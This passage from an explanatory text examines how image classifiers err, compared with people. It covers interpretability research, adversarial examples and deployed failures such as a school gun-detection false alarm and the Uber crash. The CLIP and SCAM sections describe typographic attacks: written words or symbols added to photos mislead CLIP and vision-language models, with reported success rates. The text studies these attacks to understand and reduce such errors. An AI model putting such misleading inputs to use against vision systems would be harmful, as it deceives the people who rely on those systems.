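In about 85 of the 120 pairs of categories, people mistook one category for the other slightly more often than the reverse. The networks' confusions were lopsided in about 64 pairs, but the average difference was more than three times as large. Overall, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19 had much more lopsided confusions than people did. Their accuracy on these pictures wasn't significantly different from people's, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed this.

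The networks' excess errors were spread over about five categories on average, compared with about six for people. The networks were therefore not quite putting every doubtful picture in one favourite category, which would produce strong one-way confusions. The category that received the most excess errors also changed between distortions more often than it did for people. A network might overuse one label when the picture is noisy and another when it is blurred.

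Training on distorted pictures brought some networks' overall asymmetry down to the human level. Their asymmetries were weak, like people's, but appeared in fewer pairs of categories. Accuracy may partly explain both results, because these networks made fewer mistakes than people on the distorted pictures. Fewer mistakes leave less room for a large difference between how often A is mistaken for B and how often B is mistaken for A, and a pair that is never confused can't show a difference at all.

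Breadth depends heavily on the amount of data because almost any difference counts, even a single extra mistake in one direction. When Caglar and colleagues combined several levels of distortion to study 15 newer models, human breadth was 0.923. Individual people had lower breadth than people pooled together, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of trials. Strength depends less on the amount of data. Every individual person's strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, well below the 0.121 to 0.154 for the ordinary convolutional networks and one group of distortion-trained ones.

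Among the newer models, those ranked most human-like by error consistency, including CLIP and large transformers, had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for humans. Their confusions were also more lopsided overall. A model can therefore have high error consistency, misclassifying many of the same pictures as people do, and still lean towards different answers. The comparison covers only 16 categories, and nobody has matching human data for a much longer list.

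Caglar and colleagues also asked whether the direction of errors affects how well a system performs as pictures get worse. They treated each observer as a noisy channel that takes in a picture's true category and puts out an answer. From the table of mistakes, they estimated how serious each confusion was to the observer, then calculated how much information about the category an efficient channel would need to keep the seriousness of its errors below a given level. In simulations with equal accuracy, many weak directional biases and a few strong ones had opposite effects on this trade-off between information and error. But in the real data, accuracy accounted for most of the relationship, so the simulations are the main evidence that direction matters independently of accuracy.

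### Training towards human similarity judgements

If ordinary training leaves these differences in place, one remedy is to train networks on human similarity judgements as well as labels. These judgements can add information that the label "komondor" lacks, such as the fact that people consider a komondor closer to a chihuahua than to a mop.

Odd-one-out choices make this simple to express. Suppose a network gives the komondor and the mop a similarity of 0.8, the komondor and the chihuahua 0.5, and the mop and the chihuahua 0.2. The most similar pair is the dog and the mop, so the network leaves out the chihuahua, while a person would probably leave out the mop. A program can multiply the similarities by a constant, say 10, and apply softmax to get the network's confidence in each pair:

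$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{10 s_{ij}}}{e^{10 s_{12}} + e^{10 s_{13}} + e^{10 s_{23}}}$$

The model gives the pair of dogs, which is the human choice, a confidence of only about 0.05, so the loss is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3. Training brings the two dogs' embeddings closer together and moves the mop's away. Other sets of three can teach finer distinctions, such as which of three dogs is the odd one out, or coarser ones, such as the difference between animals and tools.

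Born and colleagues improved agreement with people by supplying the missing context and applying a learned adjustment to the embeddings. Muttenthaler and colleagues pursue the same aim in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). Xu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that closer alignment with people also makes models more robust.

Adjusting only the finished embeddings can't separate a komondor from a mop if both have the same embedding. Human judgements are also an uncertain training target, because they mix how things look with what they are. A network trained to group two dogs together may learn what people consider related without learning to detect the komondor's face among the pale cords of its coat.

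Success on similarity judgements does not guarantee human-like mistakes either. People judge similarity from clear pictures and in their own time, but in tests of error consistency they see distorted pictures only briefly. Caglar and colleagues say they have not yet examined models trained on human similarity judgements, so it is unknown whether such training would replace a network's few strong leanings with the many slight ones that people have.

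## What inspection of the network's internal features shows

Similarity judgements and error counts only describe a network's answers, so they can't show whether the network detects a komondor's face or just the pale cords of its coat. Researchers therefore examine the activations inside the network. They look for a unit (one of the numbers a layer computes), or sometimes a direction (a weighted combination of units), that responds strongly to both confused images. They then run thousands of other pictures through the network to see what else activates that unit or direction. Finally, they change its activation while the network processes one of the confused images and check whether the label changes.

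The last step is needed because a unit can respond to both images without affecting the label. In the toy komondor classifier, switching off a unit for the face, which had a weight of 0, would leave the score at 4.3, while switching off the cord-texture unit would lower it to 1.6. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that in real networks, too, the pictures that activate a feature most may look alike even if the feature has no influence on the output.

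A changed label can also leave it unclear what a unit represents. If switching off a unit turns "mop" into "komondor", the unit contributed to the error, but it might represent cords, paleness or a bare floor. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) addresses this by changing a feature by different amounts and reconstructing an image from the altered activations each time, so that people can see the effect. How accurately the images show the effect depends on how well the reconstruction works.

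### Drawing a picture that excites a unit

Feature visualisation produces an image that excites a chosen unit. A program starts with noise, computes how the unit's activation $a(x)$ changes with each pixel, and takes a small step that increases it:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta \nabla a(x)$$

Repeatedly changing an image along the gradient of a unit's activation gives a picture of what the unit responds to most. Researchers have made fooling images in much the same way, by following the gradient of a label's score instead.

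*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to both cars and cats' heads. The unit's visualisation contained a complete cat's head, whiskers included, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. If the unit were responding to a shared cue, such as cats' eyes looking a little like headlights, the visualisation should have contained little more than that cue. The researchers concluded that the unit detects two unrelated things, so later layers need other units to tell a cat from a car. The example explains a confusion inside the network, but it doesn't show that InceptionV1 ever labels a cat as a car.

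Units that respond to two different things are hard to visualise. The visualisation program often draws both at once, which makes no sense to a viewer, or draws one and leaves out the other. Goh and colleagues got clearer pictures by steering the program towards a theme, such as faces or written text. But the researcher has to choose the theme, and may not think of the one that would reveal an unexpected response. Goh and colleagues also had trouble getting the method to work on the largest versions of CLIP, for reasons they could not identify.

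Even a clear visualisation shows only what activates a unit most strongly. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures that activated one CLIP unit to different degrees, without seeing the activations. The unit responded most strongly to flags, country names and other signs of East Africa. Its medium-strength responses, which are far more common, were mostly to people's ethnicity. Someone who saw only the strongest examples might call it a flag detector and miss what it responds to in most of the photographs that activate it.

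### Photographs, drawings and written words

Many units in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text from the internet, respond to a subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a face unit in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. In a sample of 50 units from one of CLIP's late layers, Goh and colleagues judged 76 percent to be interpretable. They found that another 18 percent responded to several unrelated things, and could not interpret the remaining 6 percent.

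These units can be useful, because a caption may mention a name that appears only on a sign in the photograph. They also let a printed word outweigh the pictured object in the classification. In one test, a classifier built on CLIP's features ranked "Chihuahua" first for a photograph of a chihuahua, with 17.5 percent confidence. After the researchers printed "pizza" on the picture eight times, a person would still see a chihuahua, but the classifier's confidence was 83.7 percent for "pizza" and 1.5 percent for "Chihuahua".

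The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7 to 8.5 percent of the pixels. Success evidently depended a great deal on the word. "Trash" made the classifier choose "waste container" for 95.4 percent of the photographs, "shark" produced "great white shark" for 62.2 percent, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" for 46.5 percent.

Goh and colleagues found some of these words by inspecting units. One unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, reports in *multimodal neurons* that adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. This worked 36.4 percent of the time across the 1,000 photographs. Because the unit's responses indicated which symbols would produce the error, the attack is better evidence than a visualisation alone.

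Adding dollar signs still changes the picture, and may activate many units besides the finance unit. A stricter test would leave the dollar signs in place, reset only the finance unit to its value for the unmarked photograph, and check whether the label returned to a kind of dog. Goh and colleagues changed units directly in a related experiment on emotion words. They gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the unit they expected to contribute most to a word, and found that the word's score increased. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) similarly reports that changing the activations of such units in a language model that received images could remove a concept from the model's captions.

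### Written labels and newer models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models make the same mistake. They photographed everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The set has 1,162 photographs and 206 words. For comparison, they made a second version of each photograph with the word covered in the note's colour, and a third with typed text in place of the handwriting. Models had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50 percent.

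| Correct answers | Word covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large transformer, OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP (smaller transformer) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion weights | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

When an image included a note with a handwritten word on it, the original CLIP chose that word about two thirds of the time. It was almost always right when the same note was blank, so the errors came from the word rather than the note itself. Across 99 matching models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

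Both LLaVA models in the table, which answer questions about images, use this same CLIP network to process the picture, yet the larger one named the object correctly 84.9 percent of the time. CLIP's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify most of the objects, even when CLIP's closest match is the word. The failure on Tong and colleagues' photograph pairs is different, because CLIP hardly separates those photographs at all.

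Training data also affect the scores. Ten networks with the same architecture, trained on different collections of images and text, scored between 68.4 and 91.8 percent on the handwritten words. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong answer for about one photograph in eleven. The best models of late 2026 may do better. The test is also narrower than ordinary use, because a person who asks an open question doesn't offer "taxi" as one of two possible answers.

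*Dyslexify* (2025) examined where information about written words becomes available in CLIP. In CLIP's transformer versions, a list of numbers called the class token collects information from the image patches and becomes the embedding. Each layer has several attention heads, which control how much information the token takes from each patch. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations, showed that information about written words appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers, and the attention heads seemed to add it.

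A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the next step was to intervene on the network itself. *Dyslexify* removes what selected heads contribute to the class token and leaves the other computations intact. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds such heads without labelled examples and directs the class token's attention in those heads away from the image patches. It then tests the altered network on pictures with misleading words and on clean photographs. If the heads carry only information about words, suppressing them should restore correct answers on the pictures with misleading words without changing accuracy on the clean photographs. A drop in accuracy on the clean photographs would mean that the heads also help to recognise objects.

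### Splitting activations into rarely active features

Inspecting single units can miss information that a network spreads across many of them. OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but its researchers found no single unit for the city. They suspect that a direction in the network's activations, or some more complicated pattern, represents it.

A single direction can also respond to unrelated things. Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, searched a layer of Inception V3 for directions with widely varying activations and a strong effect on a label's score. For "police van", they found one that responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws. They grouped the pictures that activated it most and took each group's average activations as a new direction. One new direction responded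 to the police logo on the van and the other to dog fur.

This split does not explain why the original direction contained both features. The network may have stored two unrelated features in overlapping directions, or some training photographs of police vans may have included police dogs. The researchers estimated each direction's effect on the label from gradients, which predict the result of a small change. Changing the fur direction alone and rerunning the classifier would test more directly whether fur can produce the label "police van".

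Sparse autoencoders perform this kind of separation for a whole layer at once. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to vision transformers. An encoder turns a layer's activations $h$ into a longer list of features $f$, most of which are 0 for any one image. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up one direction for each active feature. In a common version, training minimises

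$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $\hat h$ is the rebuilt list, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using features. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (4, 3). The autoencoder could describe them with 4 of a feature in the direction (1, 0) and 3 of one in the direction (0, 1), for a total of 7. If it also has a feature in the direction (0.8, 0.6), it can use 5 of that instead, for a total of 5. The second description is sparser and has a lower penalty, so training favours it.

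A researcher then looks at the pictures that activate each feature, gives it a name such as "corded coat" and tests it by changing its value. The features found depend partly on the autoencoder. In the example, an autoencoder without the third direction would describe the same activations as two features, and a researcher would probably give them other names.

The names given to units are human interpretations, and people tend to expect them to be visual. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write descriptions whose embeddings lay close to those of matching pictures. For flower photographs, the new descriptions raised CLIP's accuracy from 63.3 to 73.7 percent. But 45 percent of them contained nothing informative about the flower; an invitation to enlarge the photo is one example. Of the informative ones, 64 percent described something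 other than the flower's appearance, such as where it grows. The experiment examined descriptions rather than individual units, but a researcher who names a unit after petals because it responds to one kind of flower could also be wrong to assume a visual meaning.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count the features active in ResNet-18 for clean and attacked ImageNet pictures, with 100,000 images in each condition. In the last group of layers, clean pictures activated an average of 126 features, pictures altered by a one-step attack activated 128, and pictures altered by a stronger attack with many steps activated 351. The layer sizes they describe match ResNet-50 rather than ResNet-18, so it is unclear which network they measured.

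The nearly threefold difference in active features suggests that the stronger attack activates many small features at once, rather than simply replacing "dog" with "cat" in the network's internal description. But other kinds of unfamiliar picture might also activate extra features, so the count alone doesn't show that those features caused the wrong label.

### When features share space

Gorton and Lewis had expected the extra activity because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of them. If few features are active at a time, the overlaps cause little trouble and the network can represent more things.

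Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the cost as follows. If each feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, then measuring feature $j$ in the combined activations $h$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the others. Suppose the "mop" direction has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 50 features unrelated to mops. An ordinary picture of a komondor activates five of them at 0.4, which adds 5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.1 to the mop reading. The network can learn to subtract that much. An attacker who activates all 50 at the same strength adds 1.0, even though the picture contains no mop.

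*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as superposition formed. The paper does not claim with confidence that this explains errors in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature was active, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. Vulnerability fell for a time when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

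Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in full-size networks, so they compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. Their interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a network that ignores fine detail might be easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

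Stevinson and colleagues predicted the form of the attack itself. In their toy task, each input number provides evidence for one class, and the network has to name the class with the most evidence. If $W_e$ is the table of weights that compresses the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the original and the wrong class, the most efficient perturbation follows

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

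The perturbation therefore changes the evidence for any class whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, including classes unrelated to either label. Perturbations from a standard attack closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to be at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as interference predicts.

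The toy networks also suggest why some adversarial pictures work on several networks. When the training data had no correlations between features, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred between networks. With strong correlations, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 percent transferred.

The researchers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, forcing the embedding through a narrow layer before the scoring step. For each attack, they measured how the perturbation affected the scores of the eight labels other than the original and the target, and compared this with the effect they predicted from the overlaps between label directions. In one example, the perturbation that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

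| Dimensions for ten labels | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The prediction works best for the network that classifies worst, and with ten dimensions it accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation. The effect can also occur without a narrow layer. When a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. It is less clear how much interference matters on ImageNet. ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for 1,000 labels, so the label directions must overlap. ResNet-50 has 2,048, enough to keep them all at right angles, although its internal layers may represent far more features than there are labels.

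Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial errors, not that it is necessary. On their account, a fragile predictive pattern of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described could be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with others that affect the label.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks, doesn't always reduce superposition, as it should if interference were the main weakness. This is the strongest evidence against interference as a general explanation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the number of effective features from sparse autoencoder activations. Adversarial training reduced that number when the task was demanding for the size of the network, but could increase it when the network had capacity to spare.

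## False recognitions in deployed systems and what they mean for trust

An error that would slightly lower a classifier's test score can, in a deployed system, bring armed police to a school or leave a car without a usable prediction of where a pedestrian is going. Investigators and journalists have traced several such errors from the sensor to the outcome, but they mostly haven't established what happened inside the software, so these cases can't show which visual cues were responsible.

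### A bag of crisps outside a Maryland school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice, and one of them was eating Doritos. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches security-camera footage for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety managers and a police department official reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

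CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police approached with guns drawn, detained all four teenagers and searched one of them before finding the crisps. It places the cancellation after the search, which conflicts with the district's timeline. The students have since sued the district, the police department and Omnilert.

Principals receive alerts and cancellations only for their information, and the district's safety staff decide whether to call the police. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why that arrangement failed. According to findings quoted in The Banner, a local news outlet, the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which could cause a user to miss the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

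Omnilert and the Inspector General disagree about what triggered the alert. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. In his report, the Inspector General attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. Neither explanation identifies the features the network used, so saying that it mistook crisps for a gun may be too simple.

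The Inspector General also concluded that the system showed no bias, reasoning that it detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. All four teenagers are Black, and the student's grandfather disputes the conclusion. Software can make more errors on pictures of one group without receiving race as an input, so a convincing test for bias would have to compare false-alarm rates between groups.

### A clarinet in Florida

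On 9 December 2025, a system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student in a hallway at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The software scans live video for weapons, and a trained employee reviews each alert before the company sends it on. An employee approved this alert, and the school went into lockdown.

The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes the police response to an alert about a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. An officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review of the picture, the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the man, a student, in the band room with a clarinet, and the police took no further action.

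The student was also wearing a tactical vest as part of a costume for a themed dress-up day, according to the police report that News 6 obtained for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025). ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that the image strongly resembled a gunman and that the company did not think it had made an error.

Alaimo has an obvious interest in that view, but the costume and the pose do make the mistake easier to understand. Although a clarinet looks little like a rifle, this one was held at the shoulder by someone dressed as a soldier, and on a security camera it misled both the software and the person checking it. This makes the case more like Zack's picture grids, which people also struggle with, than like the sheep that Microsoft's service reported in an empty field.

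### Changing labels before Uber's fatal crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the car's software had recorded. The software could label a detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
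|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Not moving and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

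The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so this was not a case of a classifier misreading a photograph. It still shows how much can depend on a label. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, and so lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road towards the car's lane.

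The software never labelled her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the person in the driver's seat until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

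The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The statement of probable cause does not mention the software's changing labels for the pedestrian. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

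### Ten false alarms a day

Uber's delay reduced the harm from false alarms but slowed the response to real danger. The schools accept more false alarms because a missed gun could be disastrous. Even a very accurate system can produce many false alarms.

Suppose a camera network examines a million objects a day and wrongly reports a gun for one harmless object in 100,000. That gives ten false alarms a day, or 10,000 in 1,000 days. Suppose one real gun appears during that time, and the system has a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The share of alarms that are true is then about

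$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.0095\%$$

or roughly one in 10,000. Perfect detection would hardly change this figure, because there is only one gun to detect. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would leave 100 of them, and slightly less than 1 percent of alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the system could report a gun for only about one harmless object in a billion.

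Such a system may still be useful. A person might need a few seconds to reject each of the ten daily pictures, and a school might accept that work in exchange for a good chance of spotting a gun. But it would be intolerable if the police responded to every alarm.

Omnilert has sent staff in Baltimore County thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent of them required a call to the police, according to The Banner. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes 99 percent of the alerts as false positives. This is a stronger claim, because an alert can be correct without requiring a call to the police. An alert about a police officer's own gun would be one example.

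A ZeroEyes spokesperson told The Washington Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Without the number of false alarms, nobody can calculate what share of its alerts were correct. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company has released little public data on accuracy or false-positive rates.

The assumed 95 percent chance of detection is also generous, because it applies only when the gun is in view. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate while an Omnilert system was running. According to the company, he had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the software, in which case better recognition would not have helped. *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (Undark, 2026), which reports the company's account, also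 notes that there is little or no empirical evidence that these systems have prevented shootings in real schools.

### Why accuracy and confidence don't reveal the problem

In the invented example, the system makes about 10,000 errors in a billion objects, so it is 99.999 percent accurate. A program that never reported a gun would make only one error and be 99.9999999 percent accurate, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick that program. Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors occur. The ten daily alarms might be spread over a hundred schools or come mostly from one corridor outside a band room.

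A high softmax confidence may mean only that the other labels fit even worse, and even a confidence that has proved reliable in testing can mislead once the mix of pictures changes. Suppose engineers test the gun detector on equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, and 95 percent of the objects that get a confidence of 0.95 really are guns. A score of 0.95 is then 19 times as common for guns as for harmless objects. If only one object in a billion is a gun in use, the odds that an object with this score is a gun are

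$$19 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

or about two in 100 million. The calculation assumes that guns and harmless objects each look the same in the schools as they did in the test. Unfamiliar lighting, costumes and camera angles could make the confidence still less reliable.

### Making confidence match the error rate

Calibration adjusts a classifier's confidence to match how often it is right. When its confidence is 0.8, it should be right about 80 percent of the time. A common method divides every logit by the same number, which engineers choose using labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on. Dividing the toy classifier's logits of 6, 4 and 0 by 2 lowers its confidence for mop from 0.88 to 0.71.

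Dividing the logits by a positive number can't change which one is largest, so the answer is still "mop". This form of calibration can lower the confidence a user sees, but it never corrects a label. Calibration also describes averages. If 90 of 100 pictures with a confidence of 0.9 are labelled correctly, the classifier is well calibrated at that level, even if the ten errors are all komondors labelled "mop" and the 0.9 is therefore worthless to someone who photographs only komondors.

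### Recognising that a picture is unfamiliar

Another safeguard is to detect pictures unlike anything in the training data. A program can compare a picture's embedding with those of the training photographs and flag the picture if none is close. This should catch many gross mismatches, such as an X-ray given to a pet classifier.

A check based on embedding distance misses errors on pictures whose embeddings are close to those of familiar pictures. The hammer labelled "shovel" in Vasudevan and colleagues' audit had an embedding close to those of real shovels, so the check would not have flagged it. The clarinet may be a similar case, because companies usually train these systems on pictures of people holding guns, and the student was posing as if holding one. Salman and colleagues' altered photographs would also pass, because their embeddings matched those of ordinary photographs.

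A system can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless pictures just because they are new. Nguyen and colleagues' retrained network did this with some recognisable PicBreeder pictures.

Correctly flagging an object as unknown helps only if the system then responds sensibly. Uber's software repeatedly labelled the woman in Tempe "other", its category for unknown objects. But it treated anything with that label as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The car was therefore less cautious than it might have been with a correct label.

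### Leaving doubtful pictures to someone else

A classifier abstains when it withholds its answer and passes the picture to a person. Under the simplest rule, it abstains whenever its highest confidence is below a threshold. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, used such a rule as a baseline for detecting errors, flagging any answer whose confidence was below the average. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 37 breeds of cat and dog, seven kinds of skin lesion, and four classes of prostate tissue.

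They report the rule's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that were wrong, and its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of wrong answers that the rule flagged. One can use these figures to estimate what would happen if a person took over every flagged picture.

| | Wrong answers before | Pictures flagged | Wrong answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 23% | about 34% | about 9% |
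| Skin lesions | 21% | about 33% | about 9% |
| Prostate tissue | 32% | about 36% | about 22% |

Abstention would more than halve the error rate on the first two sets, but a person would have to look at a third of the pictures, and about half of the flagged answers were correct. The remaining errors have above-average confidence, which makes them the most dangerous if users take confidence as a sign of reliability. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors but send even more pictures to people.

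### Asking a second model

Two classifiers with different training may make different mistakes, so a system could act only when both agree. Suppose the gun detector in the invented example is paired with a second model that has the same false-alarm rate. If their errors were unrelated, both would mistake the same harmless object for a gun once in 10 billion times, and the expected number of false alarms over 1,000 days would fall from 10,000 to 0.1. If one tenth of the first model's false alarms also fooled the second, 1,000 would remain. Requiring agreement would also lower the chance of detecting the real gun from 95 to about 90 percent if the two models missed guns independently.

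Classifiers share many errors, as DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 did on ImageNet-A. A disagreement between models doesn't show which is right. The second classifier in Vasudevan and colleagues' audit corrected old mistakes but also made many new ones. A second model is therefore most useful for deciding which pictures need another look.

### Correcting errors that people would not make

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates try to correct the worst errors automatically, rather than only flag them. They call an error "human-like" if the wrong label belongs to the same broad group as the right one, as when a Siberian husky is labelled a malamute. They call it "non-human" if the wrong label belongs to a different group, as when a dog is labelled a cat or a malignant lesion is labelled benign.

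Their method adds two small models after the main classifier. The first uses the classifier's list of confidences to predict whether its answer is wrong. If the first model predicts an error, the second predicts whether that error is human-like or non-human. The system keeps the original label unless the second model predicts a non-human error. It then switches to the label with the highest confidence in the other group. Suppose the confidences are 0.5 for one breed of dog, 0.2 for another and 0.3 for a breed of cat. If the second model predicts a non-human error, the answer changes from the first dog breed to the cat breed.

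The number of non-human errors fell by 7.7 percent for the pets, 34.1 percent for the skin lesions and 12.6 percent for the prostate tissue. The individual error counts are less encouraging. (The figure of 705 follows from the published totals.)

| Type of error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cats labelled as dogs | 848 | 705 |
| Dogs labelled as cats | 995 | 997 |
| Benign skin lesions labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
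| Malignant skin lesions labelled benign | 67 | 70 |
| Healthy prostate tissue labelled cancerous | 55 | 52 |
| Cancerous prostate tissue labelled healthy | 136 | 115 |

All of the improvement on skin lesions came from fewer false alarms about cancer. This spares patients needless worry and perhaps surgery, but the number of missed cancers rose slightly. The skin lesion counts therefore don't support Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's interpretation of the rise in human-like errors as a sign that the method had intercepted severe errors, such as malignant lesions labelled benign. The prostate results do show 21 fewer missed cancers.

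The model that detects errors is also weak. It scored between 0.09 and 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates made it cautious so that it would seldom disturb correct answers. Judging by its published precision and F1 scores, it flagged only about 28 percent of the errors on pets, 39 percent on skin lesions and 10 percent on prostate tissue.

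A more basic limit is that neither added model receives the picture, so both must treat a dog and a cat alike if the two produce the same confidences. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also trained a simpler alternative, a ResNet-50 that distinguishes only benign from malignant skin lesions. It was right 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for the corrected system, a difference of about 15 of the 1,512 test pictures.

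The experiment also didn't test whether people would avoid the errors it calls "non-human". The broad groups determine which errors get that label, and nobody asked people to classify the pictures. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates accept that people may make some of these errors on skin lesions too. For medicine, "harmful" would be a better name than "non-human", because the method is meant to prevent the errors with the worst consequences.

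### What human reviewers can and can't catch

In Baltimore County, reviewers recognised within about two minutes that the picture didn't justify a police response. But Omnilert had sent the alert to 15 people, and one of them acted on it separately. The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. These measures address communication, which failed here after the review had worked.

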